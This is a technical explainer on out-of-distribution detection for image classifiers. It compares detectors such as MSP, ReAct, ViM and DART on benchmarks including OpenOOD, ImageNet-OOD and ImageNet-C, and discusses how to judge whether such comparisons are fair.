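The replacement, LAION-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of other pictures, bent vertical strips and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five intensity levels, and at the highest, either people or a standard ViT do no better than chance. The best models still matched or outperformed the best of 19 volunteers at sorting the images into 16 broad categories. The study tests only classification, but the same images could be used to test whether a detector for a web-trained classifier flags distortions that are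 unlikely to appear in the classifier's training data.

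## Separating new classes from corruption

A detector that flags anything unusual will do well on both photographs of new classes and ImageNet-C, so neither result shows whether it can tell a giraffe from a blurred dog. A full-spectrum test does, because it counts the corrupted photographs as in-distribution.

### The full-spectrum test

OpenOOD v1.5 includes such a test. Zhang and colleagues keep the same five OOD sets and add three collections to the 45,000 clean ImageNet photographs on the ID side:

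- **ImageNet-C:** 10,000 images, sampled evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.
- **ImageNet-R:** all 30,000 images, which show 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on.
- **ImageNet-V2:** a later set of ordinary photographs of the 1,000 classes, collected to imitate the original validation set.

Excluding ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C supplies 10,000 of the 85,000 in-distribution images, or 11.8%, and including ImageNet-V2 lowers that share. ImageNet-R supplies three times as many images as ImageNet-C, so the test measures tolerance of paintings and toys more than tolerance of noise and blur.

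The shares matter because the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average. If collection $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the ID images, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = \sum_s w_s\, \text{AUROC}_s$$

where $\text{AUROC}_s$ compares that collection alone with the OOD images. On the near-OOD sets, MSP falls from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test, a loss of 15.2 points. Suppose MSP had ranked every ImageNet-C image below every new-class image, which is the worst possible result. That would have cost it at most 11.8% of 76.02, or about 9 points. At least six points of the loss must therefore come from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2.

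Most of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried lost more than 10 points. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. It sorts the classes into groups, trains the classifier with an "others" option in each group, and flags an image that the classifier assigns to "others" in every group. MOS is three points worse than MSP in the standard test but five points better in the full-spectrum test.

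Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give full-spectrum results for each OOD set. Their own method, RAS, keeps the order of an image's features but replaces their values. The largest feature becomes the average largest feature of ID images, the second largest becomes the average second largest, and so on. If the reference values are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, an image with features 5.0, 0.2 and 1.0 gets 3.0, 0.5 and 1.5 instead. The energy score then uses the new values. These are AUROC figures for a ResNet-50:

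| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.66% | 64.93% | 76.35% | 69.33% | 71.28% | 67.71% |
| Energy | 52.93% | 60.28% | 74.01% | 73.89% | 72.22% | 66.67% |
| KNN | 43.78% | 59.86% | 67.79% | 90.29% | 69.98% | 66.34% |
| ViM | 45.88% | 59.12% | 72.22% | 93.09% | 75.01% | 69.06% |
| RAS | 51.45% | 63.17% | 82.69% | 78.09% | 75.85% | 70.25% |
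| ASH | 54.66% | 66.38% | 89.23% | 89.53% | 81.47% | 76.25% |

ASH has the best average, but only because of the three far-OOD sets. On SSB-hard and NINCO together it averages 60.5%, about the same as MSP. RAS improves on plain energy by 3.6 points here, compared with 2.5 points in the standard test, though its own average is 16 points lower here.

KNN and ViM do worse than chance on SSB-hard. Contamination with ImageNet objects may be part of the reason, because a good detector should score a clear photograph of an ImageNet object as more in-distribution than a cartoon or a noisy picture of one.

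### Training on altered images

Changing how the classifier is trained can help with full-spectrum detection. Data augmentation shows the classifier altered copies of its training photographs with the original labels, which teaches it to ignore the alterations. Zhang and colleagues combined several kinds of augmentation with existing scores. One of these was SHE, which measures how well an image's features match the typical features of its predicted class. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on all the ID images, including the shifted ones, and the full-spectrum AUROC:

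| Training | What it does to the photographs | Accuracy | MSP, near-OOD | SHE, near-OOD | SHE, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No special alteration | 54.35% | 60.79% | 61.21% | 83.04% |
| RandAugment | Applies randomly chosen edits | 55.57% | 61.36% | 64.41% | 76.68% |
| StyleAugment | Repaints them in other styles | 55.44% | 62.09% | 66.64% | 82.64% |
| DeepAugment | Distorts them with another network | 57.82% | 63.51% | 68.27% | 78.85% |
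| AugMix | Blends several edited copies | 57.46% | 63.14% | 69.66% | 83.06% |

AugMix with SHE had the best near-OOD result of any combination, 69.66%. Augmentation raised SHE's near-OOD results by 3 to 8 points but MSP's by less than 3, so the benefit depends heavily on the detection method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely more on features tied to the class and less on accidental ones, such as fine-grained patterns, which OOD images might also contain. That doesn't explain why far-OOD results barely changed with AugMix and fell by more than 6 points with RandAugment, a question they leave open.

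They also tried two networks that had the same transformer architecture as an ordinary ImageNet classifier but much broader training. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, did better than the ordinary classifier in every test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images but had no clear advantage on near-OOD ones.

### How ImageNet-OOD was built

A full-spectrum score mixes several kinds of changed image, and OOD photographs from another source may differ from ImageNet in style as well as in content. ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues at Princeton built to study new classes on their own, reduces the second problem. It takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, from which ImageNet-1K itself comes. The selection had five steps:

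1. Remove the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader class that contains one and every narrower class within one. "Frozen dessert" has to go, for example, because it includes ice cream.
2. Remove all living things. WordNet, which organises the classes, doesn't record that cattle are herbivores, so its hierarchy can't show that pictures of "herbivore" may be pictures of cattle.
3. Remove classes that the classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case a cat is an unusual animal and not clearly something new.
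4. Compare the remaining candidates with ImageNet-1K classes by eye, and drop lookalikes such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins in a photograph.
5. Look through the images for wrong labels.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors. It has over five times as many images as NINCO but was checked much less thoroughly. The second step left 5,074 candidate classes, and comparing each one with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore compared a candidate only with known classes directly beside it in the hierarchy, such as an oven with a microwave, which left 13,831 pairs. They assumed that classes in distant parts of the hierarchy rarely look alike. Yet in their own example, an aqualung nearly always appears on a scuba diver, and those two classes are far apart in the hierarchy.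 The final review took six hours, which is less than a second per image unless several people shared the work.

Leaving out living things also means that ImageNet-OOD can't show how a detector would handle a giraffe.

### New classes against changed images

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of them. The ID images are clean ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and changed images of known classes in the other two. MaxCosine uses the angle between an image's features and the weights for each class.

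| Score | Clean vs OpenImage-O | Clean vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| MaxCosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% |

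On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it is slightly worse than MSP, and the best method, MaxCosine, beats MSP by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more images in unusual styles, so some of the apparent progress in recognising new classes was probably progress in recognising unusual styles. All 13 networks are convolutional and were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the results may differ for newer transformers.

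The ImageNet-C column is a purer test of corruption than OpenOOD's, because its ID side has no paintings or clean photographs. MSP scores 55.5%, little better than chance, and KNN scores 39.7%, which is worse than chance.

What this means for someone running a detector is easier to see at a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues set each threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many *correctly classified* known-class images the detector would also flag:

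| Score | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP and ViM look about equally good on clean photographs, but if the camera becomes noisy, ViM rejects 85% of the classifier's correct answers.

### Sensitivity to a harmless change

Detectors might flag the corrupted images more often simply because those images are farther from ImageNet than the new-class images are. Yang and colleagues checked this with ImageNet-R. They used a separate network, trained without labels on a different image collection, to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet photograph. They then split each of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by this distance.

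Groups farther from ImageNet were easier to detect, but at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the restyled images in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues fitted a line to the results for each collection. The intercept for energy was between 0.85 and 0.87 for ImageNet-R and between 0.76 and 0.78 for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the two ranges overlapped. The intercepts describe images at zero distance, so they are a rough summary if the slopes also differ. The distances might also differ with another network.

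Yang and colleagues illustrate this with one photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. They then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but the figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. One photograph proves little, but it shows that a score can change a lot while the correct label and the classifier's prediction stay the same.

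They also ran seven detection scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network can't distinguish new classes from old ones, so they expected every AUROC to be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but above 50% on heavily blurred ImageNet-C images and below 50% on heavily noisy ones. The detectors therefore tended to flag blurred images and to rate noisy images as more typical than clean ones. Other untrained convolutional networks gave similar results, except with ViM on one of them.

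Yang and colleagues take this as a failed sanity check. Their argument is weaker than they suggest for KNN and the Mahalanobis distance, which still compare each input with the training images when the network is random. An untrained network's output also depends on basic properties of an image, such as how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The experiment shows that a detector can react to blur without having learned to recognise objects, and the 50% on ImageNet-OOD is good evidence that the set has few obvious differences in image quality from ImageNet.

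### When the aim is to catch errors

The results differ considerably for failure detection. With ImageNet-C as the source of known-class images, MSP's AUROC rises from 55.5% to 80.8%. Energy reaches 75.5%, ViM 70.7% and KNN 51.9%. MSP was the best of the nine scores in all five of Yang and colleagues' failure-detection comparisons.

One result looks like a contradiction. With clean ID images, MaxLogit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at detecting failures (84.1% against 86.9%), although the new-class images count as ones to flag in both tests. Splitting the ID images by whether the classifier labels them correctly explains it:

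| Comparison | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID vs new class | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified ID vs new class | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified ID vs misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a classifier that gets 78% of the ID images right, the first two rows combine to 0.78 × 86.9 + 0.22 × 54.7, or about 80%, for MSP and about 81% for MaxLogit. All of MaxLogit's advantage comes from the misclassified images, which it accepts more often. Yang and colleagues call this the opposite of what a detector should do, which is true if the aim is to catch errors, but it is an improvement if the aim is to detect new classes.

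### The cost of training on outliers

Augmentation with AugMix improved both accuracy on changed images and near-OOD detection. Outlier exposure can improve detection at the expense of that accuracy. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's predicted probabilities, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $u$ gives every class the same probability, which is 10% for each CIFAR-10 class. The first term rewards correct predictions on known classes, the second rewards near-equal probabilities on outliers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

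Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using images from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class sets, though not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the outliers. But it lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the second term of the loss, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a large and varied set of images, and so makes its predictions on unusual images of known classes uncertain too.

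A test with only clean images could easily miss this cost. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same outliers. Near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.03% with plain MSP to 94.82% with outlier exposure, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a point, from 95.06% to 94.63%. (Li and colleagues report a more serious loss of clean accuracy.)

Nobody seems to have measured the trade-off on the full ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues left outlier training out of that benchmark because outliers that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find, and no such method had yet succeeded at that scale. On ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes, they used the other 800 classes as outliers. Near-OOD AUROC rose by only 1.5 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by 1.1, a much smaller benefit than on CIFAR-10.

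### Corrupting both sides

A low score with ImageNet-C on the ID side has two possible explanations. Corruption may have destroyed the information that distinguishes known from new classes. Or the detector may still distinguish them but react even more strongly to the corruption. Consider an invented detector that gives every image 10 points, then takes away 3 if the class is new and 4 if the image is corrupted:

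| | Known class | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 7 |
| Corrupted | 6 | 3 |

This detector has an AUROC of 100% when both the ID and OOD images are clean. If only the ID images are corrupted, the AUROC falls to 0%, because 6 is less than 7. If both sets are corrupted equally, it returns to 100%. This control shows that the detector could recognise new classes all along, because corruption no longer distinguishes the two sets.

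Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test with ImageNet. They applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to both the ID images and five OOD sets. The design also matches many real conditions, since fog on a road obscures familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike. These are AUROC figures for a large convolutional network:

| Score | Clean, average of five sets | Corrupted, average of five sets | Corrupted ImageNet-O | Corrupted Places |
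|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.94% | 72.81% | 62.18% | 73.10% |
| Energy | 85.52% | 76.15% | 63.65% | 77.66% |
| ODIN | 81.86% | 80.01% | 59.91% | 83.67% |
| KNN | 75.87% | 37.77% | 53.73% | 30.68% |
| ViM | 87.60% | 30.28% | 54.02% | 25.72% |
| DART | 96.13% | 89.05% | 66.63% | 92.96% |

MSP loses 14 points even when images from the known and new classes are equally corrupted, so corruption removes some of the information it relies on. ODIN loses less than two points. KNN and ViM drop far below chance, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the training statistics these methods use. But a poor fit between those statistics and the corrupted images should only push the AUROC towards 50%, so something must be systematically reversing the order of the scores.

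DART, their own method, uses no training statistics. It learns from the stream of test images as they arrive, in batches that mix known and new classes without labels:

1. In the first batch, split the images into two groups by MSP, and average the features of each group. These averages are the ID and OOD prototypes.
2. For each image in the next batch, measure the distance $d_{\text{ID}}$ to the ID prototype and $d_{\text{OOD}}$ to the OOD prototype, and compute the score $1 - d_{\text{ID}}/(d_{\text{ID}} + d_{\text{OOD}})$. An image at distances of 2 and 6 gets 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.
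3. Split the new batch by this score, leave out images far from both prototypes' groups, and move each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average.
4. Do this at several layers of the network and average the scores. In one of their examples, noise made the later layers less useful and blur made the earlier ones less useful.
5. Every few batches, check against MSP whether the prototypes have changed places, and swap them back if so.

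The prototypes can follow a change in the weather because both move with it. But DART has an advantage over the other scores in the table because it processes many OOD images from the same dataset before it scores the next one. By default, half of every batch was OOD. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five OOD sets in one stream, using a ResNet-50 and clean images, the AUROC fell to 68.08%. They consider such a mixture unrealistic. DART worked when only 1% of the images were OOD, but the prototypes had to be initialized in a special way.

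DART's high scores may also not reflect the recognition of new classes. ImageNet objects appeared in 59.5% of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, so a perfect new-class detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.405 × 1 + 0.595 × 0.5, or about 70%. DART reaches 92.96%, so unless Lee and colleagues used a much cleaner selection of Places, it must be flagging many photographs that contain ImageNet objects. It has probably learned to tell one dataset from another, as would be expected from comparing the average ID image with the average OOD image. On ImageNet-O, whose images come from the same source as ImageNet-1K, DART is only four points better than MSP. But ImageNet-O is also harder for other reasons, so corrupting ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet equally would be a better test.

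### Identifying the kind of shift

The invented detector gave a clean new-class image 7 points and a corrupted known-class image 6. Because it accepts higher scores, no threshold can accept the corrupted image and flag the new-class one. A second score that measures only corruption would solve the problem, because the detector could then recognise an image with 6 points and visible corruption as a known class.

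*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends this idea by trying to identify what kind of shift an image has. It first proves that a single score can't always do this. Suppose four ID images are equally likely and have scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2. A second source might produce only the first and third images, and a third source only the second and fourth. All three sources produce scores of 1 and 2 equally often, so no test based on the score can tell them apart. The general proof similarly moves some probability from one group of images to another group with the same score.

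The proof shows that such sources exist, but not that real corrupted images and real new-class images are among them. The same argument applies to any list of scores that leaves some images indistinguishable, including the paper's own list, so the case for using many scores has to come from experiments.

The paper's method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. DISC adds noise to a test image at several strengths, uses the model to remove it, and compares the results with the noisy inputs. It measures differences in pixels, local structure, texture, fine detail, and overall appearance as measured by a recognition network, among other things. An unfamiliar shape and an unfamiliar texture should affect different measurements and show up at different noise strengths. Together, the measurements form a long list of numbers that describes the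 image.

For ImageNet, the other "kinds" were ImageNet-A (difficult photographs of known classes), ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table shows how well each method detected shifted images in general, and how often a small network could identify the kind of shift after training on labelled examples:

| Method | AUROC, shifted or not | Kind identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.502 | 20.2% |
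| Energy | 0.506 | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.640 | 19.0% |
| All the ordinary scores together | Not given | 33.7% |
| DISC | 0.740 | 62.0% |

If the five kinds were equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so MSP alone is no use for this task. Combining the ordinary scores helps a little, and DISC does far better. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, though, the combined scores identified the kind 70.8% of the time and DISC 71.3%. The combined scores would be the better choice there, since DISC has to run a diffusion model at many noise levels for every image. On ImageNet, MSP's AUROC of 0.50 is much lower than BROAD's results for corruption or most published results for new classes, which suggests that the baselines were weak in this experiment.

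The 62% also doesn't measure how well DISC separates new classes from corruption. The paper treats every dataset as a separate kind, so telling MNIST from CIFAR-10 counts as much as telling ImageNet-O from ImageNet-C, although MNIST and CIFAR-10 are both easy to recognise by their tiny images. The small network also learned from labelled examples of every kind it was tested on. Without labels, grouping the images automatically by DISC's measurements matched the true kinds 47.8% of the time.

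## Checking that a comparison is fair

A results table can make the worse detector look better even when every number in it is accurate. A reviewer can check the comparison in roughly the order the experimenters worked, starting with how they chose each detector's settings.

### Settings chosen on the test images

Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, such as ReAct's cap or the number of neighbours in KNN. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues choose them with validation images that appear in none of the test sets. The OOD validation images must also show different classes from the OOD test images. For ImageNet-1K, the validation images are the 5,000 ID photographs they set aside and 1,763 OOD images taken out of OpenImage-O. The software tries each setting on them and uses the one with the highest AUROC in the final test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution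 Detection* follows the same rules.

Some earlier papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, tuned their detectors on the test images, which Zhang and colleagues say makes the results overoptimistic. An invented example with ReAct shows how. The figures are AUROCs:

| Cap | Validation images | SVHN | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 84% | 96% | 72% |
| 90th percentile | 86% | 93% | 76% |
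| 99th percentile | 85% | 90% | 78% |

An experimenter who picks the best cap for each test set reports 96% and 78%, an average of 87%. One who uses the validation images to choose a single cap picks the 90th percentile, which gives 93% and 76%, an average of 84.5%. No single cap achieves both 96% and 78%, and an operator can't switch caps without knowing what kind of image will arrive next.

Detectors with more settings gain more from this kind of tuning. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tries five settings for KNN, six for ReAct and 42 combinations for GEN, while MSP has nothing to tune. If the tuning were done on test images, GEN would have 42 chances of a lucky result and MSP only one. Trying too few settings can also be unfair. For example, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* shows that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on skin photographs with ink marks depends heavily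 on which layer supplies the features.

Choosing the detector on the test images has the same effect. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L, the best FPR@95 figures on the 11 older sets come from seven different scores. Picking the best score for each set is reasonable for comparing how hard the datasets are, which was their purpose, but no single detector achieved all those results.

OpenOOD's validation images come from the same collection as one of its test sets, so they may favour settings that work well on that test set. This matters less for SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet-C, so a tester can choose settings using the OpenOOD images and keep all three sets for the final test.

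A tester who has no OOD images can simulate some, for example by altering ID images with the methods attackers use to fool classifiers. But *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that generating such images has its own setting, and that earlier work gave no good way to choose it.

### The classifier behind the scores

ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc scores on Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, but both did much worse on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T. The relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate at classifying in-distribution images, but had no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because most post-hoc scores were designed for convolutional networks.

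Rozumnyi and colleagues' results on Fi-ImageNet-1k suggest a less tidy pattern. These are FPR@95 figures, so lower is better:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | SwinV2-B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 71.1% | 78.5% | 75.7% | 66.7% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 76.3% | 70.2% | 81.7% | 66.4% |

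ASH again does badly on the three transformers, but it does just as badly on ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional. ReAct is the worst of all 21 scores on this ResNet-50 and close to the best on EVA02-L. Relative Mahalanobis beats MSP on four of the networks. It does worse than MSP on SwinV2-B, although it has the higher AUROC there (76.0% against 71.7%).

How a network was trained can matter as much as its architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50s. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. ReAct, ASH and a related score called SCALE achieved their best or nearly best results with the original training recipe, which is also the one researchers most often use to develop detectors. GRAM, which uses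 statistics from many layers, was more stable, losing an average of only 1.7 points on the other recipes.

A more accurate classifier did not guarantee better detection either. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2%, then fell slightly. Above that accuracy, the correlation was only −0.08, so it is safer to say that extra accuracy stopped helping than that it did harm. A fair table should therefore compare all the detectors on the same trained network, and preferably repeat the comparison on several others.

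### Which datasets the authors chose

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that no detector is best on every dataset. They compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of small datasets, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN as the ID set and the same training procedure throughout. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but no method beat another on all 16. When they trained on only a tenth of the ID images, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 pairs, probably because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few images.

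Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets of points on a plane to show why the ranking of methods can change. In one, the OOD points lie far from every ID point and from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score reaches 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near both the boundary and a few stray ID points. MSP reaches 100% and the distance score only 32.5%.

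Their results also show how much tuning on OOD images can change a comparison. With the smaller training sets, ODIN beat MSP on 13 of the 16 pairs using standard settings and on all 16 after such tuning. If a paper reported only the tuned results, ODIN would seem clearly better.

### What the classifier has already seen

A network trained on more than ImageNet-1K may have seen classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and large web collections almost certainly contain house numbers and product pictures of clothes. If a table compares a detector on a web-trained network with one on a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the difference in results may come from the training data.

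Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect in NINCO, where 55 of the 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine do not. If pretraining helps mainly by showing the network the "new" classes in advance, it should help more with the 55. The table shows how many percentage points lower FPR@95 was for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K than for one with the same architecture and no pretraining:

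| Network and score | 55 overlapping classes | 9 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MSP | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, MSP | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Three of the four rows show the expected pattern, and the last shows the opposite. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference overall, and urged caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty. Nine classes are too few to rule out an effect of exposure. But pretraining also helped considerably with those nine, so exposure can't be the only reason pretraining helps.

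The type of pretraining matters too. These are average FPR@95 figures on NINCO with the relative Mahalanobis distance:

| Network | Training before ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 31.1% |
| DeiT3-B, a ViT with another training recipe | ImageNet-21K | 86.7% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then part of ImageNet-21K | 87.2% | 47.3% |
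| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9% | 54.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M, about 300 million images | 86.8% | 68.7% |

The most accurate network is much worse at detection than the ordinary pretrained ViT-B. EfficientNet-B7 became more accurate with the extra images but worse at detection, at least with this score.

In OpenOOD's tests, DINOv2 improved on an ordinary classifier more consistently than CLIP did, but the difference in pretraining may not be the only reason. DINOv2 had a final layer trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP compared each image with the names of the classes. Zhang and colleagues could use only MSP and MaxLogit with CLIP, and they considered it too early to draw conclusions about CLIP's near-OOD performance.

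A pretrained network's better results are an advantage for someone who plans to use that network, provided the new classes in their data resemble those in the test. But those results aren't evidence that the detector is better.

### When the average picks the wrong detector

Suppose a paper reports these AUROCs for two invented detectors, counting every image in the four sets as one to flag:

| Detector | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet-C | NINCO | Mean |
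|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90% | 70% | 89.75% |
| B | 97% | 96% | 75% | 82% | 87.5% |

Detector A has the higher mean, but it ranks 30% of the NINCO pairs wrongly, compared with 18% for B. B is the better choice for finding new kinds of animal in ordinary photographs. A's mean is higher only because of ImageNet-C, whose images a new-class detector shouldn't flag. Without that column, the means are 89.7% for A and 91.7% for B.

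The mean also depends on how many easy sets it includes. A leads by about three points on each set like SVHN or Fashion-MNIST, so four of them would cancel its 12-point deficit on NINCO. Nobody chooses the number of easy sets to match how often such images occur in practice.

An average over a dataset can hide differences between its classes. On a pretrained ViT, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MaxLogit had a much lower average FPR@95 than MSP on NINCO, but the improvement came mainly from the easier classes. On the hardest classes, the two methods were about equal. They regard a consistent improvement across most classes as stronger evidence for a method than a better mean.

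### When new classes are rare

OpenOOD compares 45,000 ID photographs with up to 49,000 OOD images, but OOD images may be far rarer in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, and the detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. These rates correspond to an FPR@95 of 40% at the usual 95% threshold.

The detector catches 60 OOD images and also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. That makes 555 alarms, of which only 60, or 11%, are right. If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, the same detector would raise 3,250 alarms and 92% of them would be right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is OOD, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the ID images, the share of alarms that are right is

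$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on $\pi$, so they can't reveal this problem. Catching more OOD images hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 595 alarms, of which only 17% would be correct. The operator needs a stricter limit on false alarms, and that can change which detector is better. A limit of 0.5% of ID images allows about 50 false alarms. A detector that catches 40 OOD images at that limit is far more useful than one that catches 10, even if the second has the better FPR@95.

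An operator will seldom know $\pi$ in advance, so it helps to report results for several values. For the detector above, 1.2% of alarms are right if one image in 1,000 is OOD, and 57% if one in ten is. The false alarms probably include many ID images that the classifier gets wrong, and flagging those is useful if the target is failure detection.

### Repeated runs and margins of error

A difference between two detectors may be due to chance, either in the test images or in how the network was trained. The first source is easier to estimate. With $n$ independent OOD images and a fixed threshold, the standard error of a measured FPR@95 of $p$ is

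$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. For an FPR@95 of 40%, the margin is about 1.3 points with NINCO's 5,879 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other test sets, and the results varied about as much as it predicts. It understates the uncertainty if the aim is to predict results for other new classes, because photographs of the same class tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling whole classes gives a more honest margin.

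When two detectors have scored the same images, the interval to report is for the difference between their results. The tester can estimate it by resampling the images many times and recalculating the difference each time. The detectors' separate intervals may overlap even when one detector does better in nearly every resample.

A network trained again from a different random start may give different results, and using more test images doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times on their smaller benchmarks. The standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 was 0.06 points for MSP but 0.98 for ReAct, so a one-point lead for ReAct in a single run would be weak evidence that it is better. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training for ImageNet-1K, so they have no standard deviations for those results.

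Rankings also need confidence intervals. Across the 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, SCALE had the best average rank at 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), while GRAM averaged 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). SCALE may not be the better choice for a given network, especially since its results varied more.

### Thresholds after deployment

An operator sets the threshold on a sample of ID images, and a small sample makes the threshold unreliable. With 200 images, a threshold meant to accept 95% of ID images may accept anywhere from about 92% to 98%. With OpenOOD's 5,000 validation photographs, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

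An accurate threshold can stop working when conditions change, as the full-spectrum results suggest. If a dirty lens raised the share of ID images flagged from 5% to 20%, the detector in the example above would raise 1,980 false alarms alongside the same 60 correct ones, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

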